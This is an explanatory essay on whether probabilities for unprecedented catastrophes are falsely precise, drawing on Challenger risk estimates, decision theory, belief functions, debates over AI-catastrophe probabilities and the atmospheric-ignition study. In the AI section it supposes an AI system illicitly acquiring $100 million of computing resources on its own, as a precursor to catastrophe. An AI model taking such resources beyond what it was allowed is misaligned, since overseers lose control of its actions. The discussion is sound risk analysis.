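# False precision: the case for and against putting numbers on unprecedented catastrophes

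## What "false precision" means when the event has never happened

False precision means stating an estimate more exactly, or with more apparent authority, than the evidence supports. People most often make this charge against probabilities for disasters without a close precedent, such as the meltdown of a new type of reactor, extreme warming, or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. Defenders of such numbers reply that any decision about precautions depends on a judgement of how likely the disaster is, and that a number at least makes that judgement explicit. The term covers at least four different faults, though both sides tend to treat them as one, and evidence of one fault may not be evidence of another.

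### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. It was the 25th shuttle flight, and NASA had not lost a shuttle before. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

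The programme flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle* page, and two of them killed their crews. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' figure had been.

The contrast between the two groups is a little oversimplified. For the main engines alone, Feynman reported estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The 1 in 100 figure was also probably too low for the early flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that NASA, using everything it had learned from both accidents, calculated the risk on the first flight at about 1 in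 12.

### Terms

Precision is how finely someone states an estimate, and accuracy is how close estimates come to what happens. An unpublished shuttle analysis of 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234. Feynman had earlier written "of the order of a percent" and added that it was difficult to be more accurate. The 1998 figure is more precise than Feynman's but appears less accurate, judging by the fuller models of 2003 to 2010, which put the risk between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

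A point estimate is a single number, while a range gives the values consistent with the evidence. Two losses in 135 flights give a point estimate of about 1 in 67. Because two accidents are so few, a standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, even assuming the risk stayed constant for thirty years. The managers' figure still falls outside that range by a factor of more than a hundred, so an imprecise estimate can be enough to settle an argument.

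A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. For the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, the range safety officer used all earlier solid rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the whole class because those rockets had carried no people. The choice of class alone could therefore change the estimate about fourfold, but no proposed class gave a figure near 1 in 100,000.

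Uncertainty has two sources: randomness in a system (aleatory uncertainty) and lack of knowledge about it (epistemic uncertainty). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. If they resemble the visible ones, the chance is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for a fully inspected die with two stars, so a reader given only that number cannot know which die it describes. The boundary between the two sources also moves with knowledge. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not.

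A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, such as being 50% sure that a meeting will be unproductive. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events they predict. The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of forecasters who say 17% about hundreds of different events, roughly 17% of which then happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 17% can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

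### Four complaints

The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 each have one significant digit. Any error in the managers' estimate therefore did not come from using too many digits, and rounding could not have corrected it.

Other numbers in the shuttle's history did have too many digits. A 1995 NASA probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which computes the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it, put the risk at 1 in 131. Three years later a similar analysis gave the 1 in 234 already mentioned. Nobody needed the last digit of 131. The formula engineers used to predict how far hot gas would erode the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, is a stranger case. It made erosion vary as the 0.58 power of the heat, although, as Feynman noted, some data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half of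 it. A critic who says a number has too many digits has to show that equally reasonable treatments of the same evidence differ by more than the last digit stated, or that rounding the estimate makes it no less accurate. Showing this would justify rounding the number or giving a range, but not giving up numbers.

Another complaint is that the number leaves out model error, the possibility that the argument or calculation behind it is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that, just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have given at the time. That factor is uncertain, because it comes from one programme and from a model that its builders revised in light of the accidents it was used to study, but it fits a wider pattern. In 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the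 first few launches failed, against 7% over the long run. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely say that PRAs miss the higher early failure rate because they typically model a mature vehicle.

Here the critic has to show more than that every model might be wrong: the calculation must have a real chance of being wrong, and the risk must be materially different if it is. The objection is strongest for very small probabilities, where even a slight chance of error can outweigh the calculated figure. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. That seems right, though the record of similar models can give some idea of that chance, and the launch figures are an attempt to estimate it this way.

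The managers' number fits best under a third heading, borrowed authority, where stating a guess as a number makes it seem better supported than it is. Jones traces the origin of the booster figures in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The first of three early studies found a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid boosters. NASA set that record aside and used "engineering judgment" to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force found no quantitative justification for this. A later internal analysis put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

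To show that a number has borrowed authority, we have to show both that it didn't come from a method capable of supporting it and that readers trust it more than they would trust the same judgement in words. The booster history is very strong evidence for the first. Narayanan and Kapoor assert the second, saying that people mostly see probabilities that come from some grounded method and so extend the same trust to guesses. This is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology and needs experiments to test it.

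The shuttle gives some reason for doubt, since NASA also reassured itself without numbers. According to Jones, an Apollo-era risk assessment put the chance of success below 5%, and the agency's administrator, who felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", ended such assessments. Jones blames that decision for the shuttle's dangerous design. That is a lot to attribute to one decision, and the Apollo figure looks far too pessimistic, given that the programme went on to lose nobody in space. Still, dropping the calculations left NASA's managers with one less check on their own confidence.

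The most sweeping complaint is that no probability exists for an event that has never happened. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, records the argument that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI catastrophe has neither, so any number for it is invalid. Cosmos Institute argues that such numbers can't be tested, because if someone gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would show the figure to be wrong.

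People often use the same words for a much milder thesis. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), holds that practically any numerical probability is constructed from judgements and assumptions and is not an objective property of the world. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, similarly reads the mathematician Bruno de Finetti as denying only that probability exists out in the world. Spiegelhalter's examples include weather forecasts and health risks. An argument that covers tomorrow's rain cannot single out unprecedented disasters, so a critic who wants to rule out numbers for those alone has to show what a rain forecast has that those numbers lack, and why a credence cannot supply it. In 1985, when no shuttle had yet failed, a critic who strictly required prior occurrences would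 have had to reject the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as well as the managers' 1 in 100,000.

### How unprecedented is unprecedented?

Whether an event has happened before depends on how one describes it. Challenger was the first loss of a shuttle but roughly the 122nd failure of a solid rocket. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor call the reference class problem a matter of degree, even though they think it is fatal to AI estimates. They put coin tosses at one end, where past experience is a highly reliable guide. Car accidents come next, with risk estimates that might vary by 20% depending on which data an insurer uses. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are further out, and human extinction by AI is further still. Lohn cites estimates of that risk that differ 250-fold.

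Here, an event is unprecedented to the extent that its nearest past cases are few or unlike it and that nobody has a well-tested account of what would produce it. One can be true without the other, as with large asteroids. Nobody in historical times has observed an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often larger ones occur. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global disaster. The extrapolation is trustworthy because the same physics governs small and large impacts.

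Having many small cases is not enough without that. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a published analysis of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. This gave a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, where a very slight downward bend in the curve would cut the probability a thousandfold or more. Even the asteroid case is only partly secure. Physics determines the rate of impacts, but titotal sees no reliable empirical way to estimate the chance that people deflect the asteroid in time.

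A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* imagined a planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants now see one the size of a moon heading straight for them. The commenter argued that they need not call their chance of extinction unknowable. The essay's author agreed, because the event would be new but the mechanism would be familiar. In the AI case, the author replied, the mechanism is in dispute, and another year without catastrophe fits the alarming theories as well as the reassuring ones, so it cannot decide between them.

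The shuttle was in this position before 1986, when it had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the record barely favoured the managers' lower figure. Even if the risk had been 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about one in eight.

Besides the clean record, there was evidence that the O-rings had eroded on several flights. In clearing Challenger's last launch, officials pointed to one earlier flight, 51-C, where the erosion was only a third of the ring's radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so they spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman thought the same erosion showed that the design had already failed, because its makers had never intended the rings to erode at all. The LessWrong essay argues that rival camps' estimates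 may never converge, in part because the same evidence can push them in opposite directions. The camps did read the O-ring evidence in opposite ways. But the evidence was still informative despite the disagreement, because anyone could have checked before the launch why Feynman's reading was better.

### Which evidence bears on which complaint

Researchers can test directly for excess digits by rounding the thousands of scored predictions from forecasting tournaments and checking whether the scores get worse, at least for questions that resolve within months or a few years. To assess model error, they can examine calculations that people made before the outcome was known. For example, they can compare the accident rates computed for nuclear reactors with the accidents that followed, or look at published results that later turned out to be mistaken. To study borrowed authority, they need to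 trace where a figure came from and run experiments that give some readers a judgement in words and others the same judgement as a number.

No experiment can settle whether a one-off event has a probability, because the dispute is over what "probability" means and how a rational person may use it. But forecasters have given probabilities to many political events that will never recur, and if those forecasts prove well calibrated, critics can no longer say that uniqueness alone makes a probability meaningless.

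## Can a one-off event have a probability? Arguments from theory

In 1921, two economists independently argued that some uncertainties can't be given a number. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that a firm that knows the probability of every outcome can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, so profit must come from what the firm can't measure. He used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, and he criticized attempts to turn one into the other. Lord Kelvin's saying that knowledge without measurement is meagre, he wrote, largely means in practice "if you cannot measure, measure anyhow!" (quoted in Mises Wire).

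In his *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He held that many of these relations have no numerical value, and that some can't even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave examples of what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and even the weather is only moderately so. But he wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970, and he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases.

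Keynes did not think this excused anyone from deciding. People have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices reflect a correct view of it, and that the majority knows better than they do. He thought these conventions were flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly. When the article appeared in early 1937, war in Europe was about two and a half years away. A government that declined to put a probability on war still had to set an arms budget, and any budget would have been sensible at some probabilities of war and reckless at others.

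Knight and Keynes were right that one-off events offer nothing like a roulette wheel's symmetry or an insurer's records from which to determine a probability. That doesn't mean every estimate is equally bad, or that people can avoid acting on one.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey answered Keynes in a 1926 essay. He said he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and proposed to measure belief by what people do. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads who thinks the left-hand road is probably right may still walk across a field to ask someone. The less sure the traveller is, the further it is worth walking.

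Prices make the measurement more exact. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $20, your credence in the event is 20%. Bruno de Finetti developed a similar account in Italy. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved, without using betting prices, that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency chooses as if they assigned one definite probability to each event and maximised expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

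On this account, a one-off event has a probability in the sense that a person has a credence in it, even if the event belongs to no series. The account also gives a reason why credences should obey the rules of probability.

Suppose an engineer gives a reactor a 4% chance of an accident started by an earthquake, a 3% chance of an accident started by anything else, and a 5% chance of an accident of any kind. Suppose also that any accident would close the plant, so there can be at most one. A bookmaker sells the engineer two tickets, one for $4 that pays $100 if an earthquake starts an accident, and one for $3 that pays $100 if anything else does. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from the engineer, for $5, that pays $100 if there is an accident of any kind. If there is no accident, no ticket pays. If there is one, the engineer collects $100 from the bookmaker and owes the bookmaker $100. In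 both cases the engineer has paid $7 for tickets and received $5, and so loses $2.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent if no one could make a Dutch book against them. Incoherent credences can cause problems outside gambling too. An agency with the engineer's credences might fund accident prevention as if the risk were 7% and plan evacuations as if it were 5%.

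Coherence is a weak requirement, though. The engineer could repair the credences by raising the overall figure to 7% or by cutting the separate figures to 3% and 2%. Separate figures of 40% and 30% with an overall figure of 70% would be just as coherent. NASA's managers were coherent too, provided they matched their 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle with a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of getting it back. The Dutch book argument shows that some combinations of credences are faulty, but not that any particular credence has support.

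Reviewing Ramsey's papers in 1931, Keynes accepted much of the theory but thought Ramsey had failed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general. An online essay, *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, makes a related complaint. Its author knows of no theorem showing that someone who puts all their background knowledge into a personal starting probability will do better than someone who uses a more standardised method.

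Followers of Ramsey usually reply that people who start with different credences will tend to converge as observations come in, provided they agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis. This happens quickly for a coin, but for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, it depends on finding observations that are more probable under some hypotheses than others.

### A number that works like a probability

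The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends probabilities for unique events on more practical grounds. He points out that nobody objects to saying that people are unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. But they are also unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and a speaker who wants to distinguish these cases soon runs out of adverbs, whereas whole percentages offer a hundred grades.

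Alexander's best example is a hypothetical forecast from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, that gives a 17% chance of Joe Biden being impeached. Unlike 38%, this number would come from a well-calibrated team, other good forecasters would land close to it, and it would move sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would also do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone has a metaphysical objection to calling it a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

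This answers the complaint about uniqueness well, since a Biden impeachment would have been as much a one-off as any disaster. But Alexander also offers a shmrobability of 20% that AI destroys humanity before 2100, and asks readers to treat it like the others. That estimate lacks most of the properties that made the 17% useful. The team earned its record on questions that resolved, and nobody has such a record on human extinction. Careful forecasters also disagree widely, and Lohn cites a 250-fold gap between their estimates.

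Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. He gives 50% to heads on a fair coin, 50% to heads on a coin with a bias in an unknown direction, and 50% to one of two arbitrary groups of outcomes from a process he knows nothing about. Listeners who want to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask, just as they would have to after a plain "no" or "I'm not sure".

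On a single toss, the chance of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. The two cases differ once there are earlier tosses to learn from. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin, but 11/12, or about 92%, for the other. So two people who both say 50% today may have good reason to disagree about whether to pay for more research before acting. Keynes allowed for this in 1921 by distinguishing the balance of the evidence from its weight, which is roughly how much evidence there is.

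It is more doubtful that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, because treating the possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one describes them. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes this problem for a quantity and its reciprocal. Suppose all you know about some kind of disaster is that it strikes, on average, once every 100 to 1,000 years. If you treat every interval in that range as equally likely, the chance that the interval is under 200 years is 11%. An interval under 200 years is the same as a rate above 0.5% a year, but if you treat every rate between 0.1% and 1% as equally likely, the chance is 56%, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer intervals or rates.

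Alexander's fallback argument is that nobody really has zero knowledge. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, and AI seems likelier to do so than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker. That seems fair, but the estimate then depends on this background knowledge, which may only support something much less precise than a single number.

### Urns, ranges and Elga's bets

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described some ordinary choices that no single set of credences can explain. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are yellow and black in unknown proportions. When the prize is the same, most people prefer to bet on red rather than yellow, but they also prefer to bet on "yellow or black" rather than "red or black".

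If these people had a definite credence in yellow, their bet on red would imply that it was below one third. But their preference for "yellow or black" over "red or black" would imply that it was above one third, since black appears in both options. Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins, which would imply that their credences in red and in black for the unknown urn were both below 50%.

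These choices violate Savage's axioms, and his defenders can call them mistakes. But the choices follow a clear pattern, since people favour bets whose odds they know. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people stood by their choices even after considering the conflict with the axioms.

Several philosophers have concluded that a credence can be a range, or more exactly a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence. A person facing Ellsberg's first urn would then have a credence of exactly one third in drawing red and a range from zero to two thirds for yellow. Someone who judged each bet by its worst case would choose as most people do.

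Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, collects statements of the view that evidence sometimes doesn't justify a single probability, before attacking it. In his example, a stranger pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems arbitrary to put the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 18%, 54% or 91%. Isaac Levi wrote that in some such cases a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". James Joyce held that a person's credences should be spread out to the extent that the evidence is indefinite, so more computing power or a better brain would not help. Mark Kaplan called the demand for a single number "the sin of false precision".

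Elga replies with two bets on some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

You know about both bets in advance, and you are offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both. No one with a sharp credence in H would do that, because bet A is attractive when that credence is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%. But suppose your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%. For each bet, some probabilities in that range favour taking it and others count against it. It is natural to say that each bet is optional, but then you may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

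Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. But then a $100 ticket on H is worth exactly $45, and anyone who found a credence of exactly 45% suspicious should find that price suspicious too. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows the range, so that bet B becomes attractive. In that case, putting on a rain poncho could require you to become more confident of rain. A third is to plan to take bet B after refusing bet A. Elga answers that if you care only about money, what you did a minute ago gives you no reason to treat bet B differently now.

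Elga's opponents found a better reply. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a correction to his paper, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against people who look ahead and judge each option by its lowest expected result across the range. With the range of 10% to 80%, such a person knows that if they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B, which alone could have an expected loss of $7.50, and end with nothing. If they accept bet A, they will also accept bet B, because bet A alone could have an expected loss of $5, while the two together pay $5 for certain. Since a certain $5 is better than nothing, they accept both bets.

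Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend this rule against Elga, who points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler adds that Elga valued bet A without accounting for what the person would do next. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

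After this exchange, ranges remain defensible as long as they come with a suitable rule for choosing. Even if Elga's argument had succeeded, it would have weakened the case against p(doom) less than critics might fear. He says that two people with the same evidence could rationally hold different sharp credences. His requirement, like the Dutch book argument, concerns the form of a person's opinions, so an arbitrary number would satisfy it. Ranges can also be falsely precise. Someone who says "10% to 80%" has given two exact numbers, and may have no better reason for 10% than for 7%.

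### Belief and plausibility

A range still consists of probabilities. Lohn recommends adding another kind of number for AI risk, from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with three unseen faces, the Belief in a star is 1/6, the Plausibility is 4/6, and the difference, 3/6, represents ignorance.

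Lohn writes each state of opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the certainty that the event will happen by the sum of the two certainties, leaving ignorance out. Another convention would split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The table shows what each convention gives for the die and for three triplets that Lohn discusses.

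| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, ignorance left out | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance could hold [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, the expert thinks the question is well understood and the risk is like the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards, while in the second, the expert has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker would want to know which case applies, because research could be worth a great deal in the second and nothing in the first. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only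 over the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has asked the groups.

If ignorance is left out, someone with modest evidence for a catastrophe and none against it gets a probability of 100%, as the last row of the table shows. Lohn gives this triplet as one that an expert might have in mind when saying "probability" but meaning Belief, so using the words loosely can make a conversion badly wrong.

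Belief functions are most useful for testimony. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives 0.8 Belief in his guilt but not 0.2 Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may accuse the right man by luck. Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable, which rules out a combination with a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The remaining weights are 0.2 for Mustard (only Peacock is reliable), 0.15 for Plum (only Scarlett is) and 0.05 for ignorance (neither is).

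The rules for combining evidence treat the impossible 0.6 differently. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, giving 0.5 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, which leaves Mustard at only 0.2.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give unreasonable results. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the tumour's weight up to 1, which makes certain a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

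The example depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis no chance. If each reserves 5% for having misjudged the case entirely, the same rule gives 48% for meningitis, 48% for concussion and 1% for a tumour. So the rule works reasonably when doctors admit they might be wrong. But when experts contradict each other sharply, as they do about AI, a small change in the inputs can move a probability from 100% to 1%.

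Even when experts disagree only mildly, the combined estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Lohn imagines two experts who assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. If they treat the remaining probability as ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign it all to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 0.042 by Dempster's rule and 0.03 by Yager's. All three results assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have only read the same articles, Lohn prefers a kind of averaging, which would give about 0.17 for experts without ignorance. AI experts read many of the same articles, so something like 0.17 is usually the most sensible of these estimates.

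Lohn admits that different techniques can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of probabilities. He advises asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a disaster, as well as how likely they think it is. Their answers would be useful even to someone who never calculated a triplet. But an expert who writes down 0.996 for ignorance has no better source for that figure than for the original 25%.

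### When rival theories fit the same history

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (LessWrong, February 2026) accepts most of Ramsey's position, including that probabilities are degrees of belief. It imagines a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks. It argues that asteroid impacts have canonical probabilities but AI catastrophe does not.

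The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose that an alarming theory of AI implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and a reassuring theory implies 1%. Anna starts out favoring the alarming theory by 9 to 1, and Ben favors the reassuring one by 9 to 1. If they average over the two theories, Anna's probability of catastrophe is 81% and Ben's is 10%. If both theories predict exactly what happens over the next few years, Anna and Ben will still be at 81% and 10% afterward, and their numbers will reflect their starting odds rather than anything they have observed since.

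The essay explains the different starting points by comparing a framework to a programming language. The ideal reasoners it describes give more initial weight to theories with shorter descriptions, but a theory that is short in one language can be long in another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has likened building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered with a parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid. The essay suggests that disaster is the simple default in the asteroid language but takes a long explanation in the surgery language. Adding many moderate theories may not bring the estimates closer together, because changing the language can reweight whole clusters of theories at once. The disagreement has a limit, which depends on how hard it is to translate one language into the other.

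A commenter replied that strong evidence is common. AI catastrophe is not an isolated question, the commenter said, because people argue about it using models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and others challenge those models with facts about the same subjects. The commenter argued that the everyday world should therefore hold more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to overcome any starting point. The essayist answered that a lot of evidence is not enough, because the theories have to differ on it. The essayist conceded that frameworks predict some things with different accuracy, but said that successful theories are modular, so each side can adjust the parts until both fit the record.

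That last step conflicts with the essay's own assumptions. The essay assumes that every extra bit in a theory's description halves the theory's initial probability. A camp that has to add ten bits of special explanation to fit events therefore cuts its theory's initial probability about a thousandfold. Even if both theories eventually fit history perfectly, the one that needed more patching should become less probable relative to the other.

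Safe years can be evidence about the risk from AI. A theory that puts the risk at 1% in each year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000, and almost any rival theory would give them a higher one. So the essay also goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the starting odds. That is true only for theories in which the danger begins at some later threshold, such as when systems become far more capable than people. Many of the most worried people hold theories of that kind, and the safe record so far is weak evidence against those theories.

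Other evidence may be more useful. The essay imagines an AI model that finds a great many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its developers don't know about. One camp raises its estimate of the risk because it takes this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the warning to prompt governments to act. The essay presents this as a case where data increase disagreement. But the second camp has now predicted that governments will respond and that their response will make AI safer, which anyone can check over the next few years.

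Several weak clues like this can together be strong evidence. Ten independent observations, each 1.6 times as probable on the reassuring theory as on the alarming one, give a combined likelihood ratio of about 110. Anna's estimate would fall from 81% to 8%, and Ben's from 10% to 1%, though they would still disagree by a large factor. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent and that Anna and Ben agree the ratio for each is 1.6 and not, say, 0.8. The two camps often dispute that ratio.

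So the commenter is right that everyday evidence can tell the frameworks apart, but an ideal reasoner's success in doing so would not show that people have already done it. The essay proves that if the evidence fits both theories equally well, the starting odds determine the conclusion. How far the evidence about AI meets that condition is an empirical question that the mathematics can't settle. Where it does, the honest way to report the evidence is as a range wide enough to include both Anna's and Ben's estimates, which is close to what Levi and Joyce recommended.

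The essay also raises an objection about the event itself. Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history could confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might always recover later, so any workable test for the event will misclassify some futures. This is a real difficulty for that definition, but it doesn't affect an event with a deadline, such as the death of every human being before 2100.

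As a remedy, the author suggests that the camps look for precursors, observable events that both agree must come before a catastrophe. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. If the camps agreed that catastrophe was impossible without this, neither could consistently give catastrophe a higher probability than the precursor, and forecasters could estimate the precursor's probability in the ordinary way. The camps would also have to agree in advance how far their estimates should move if the precursor happened and how far if it didn't.

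## When the calculation itself may be wrong: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

The rival theories of AI risk are loose enough that each camp can adjust its own to fit events. Physicists who asked whether an experiment could destroy the world had much better theories and could use them to calculate the risk, but a calculation that gives a very small risk can still be wrong.

### Igniting the atmosphere

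During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the air around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Philip Ball recounts in the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

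Teller later wrote a fuller analysis with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, Los Alamos report LA-602. It dates from 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, according to an announcement from the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences.

The three physicists compared how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose it. Fast-moving electrons turn the energy into radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses fell to less than three times the gains, but heating enough air to that temperature would have taken far larger bombs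 than anyone was then considering. In a fireball that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect Compton had discovered.

LA-602 gives no numerical probability of catastrophe. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allows a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It recommends further work because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

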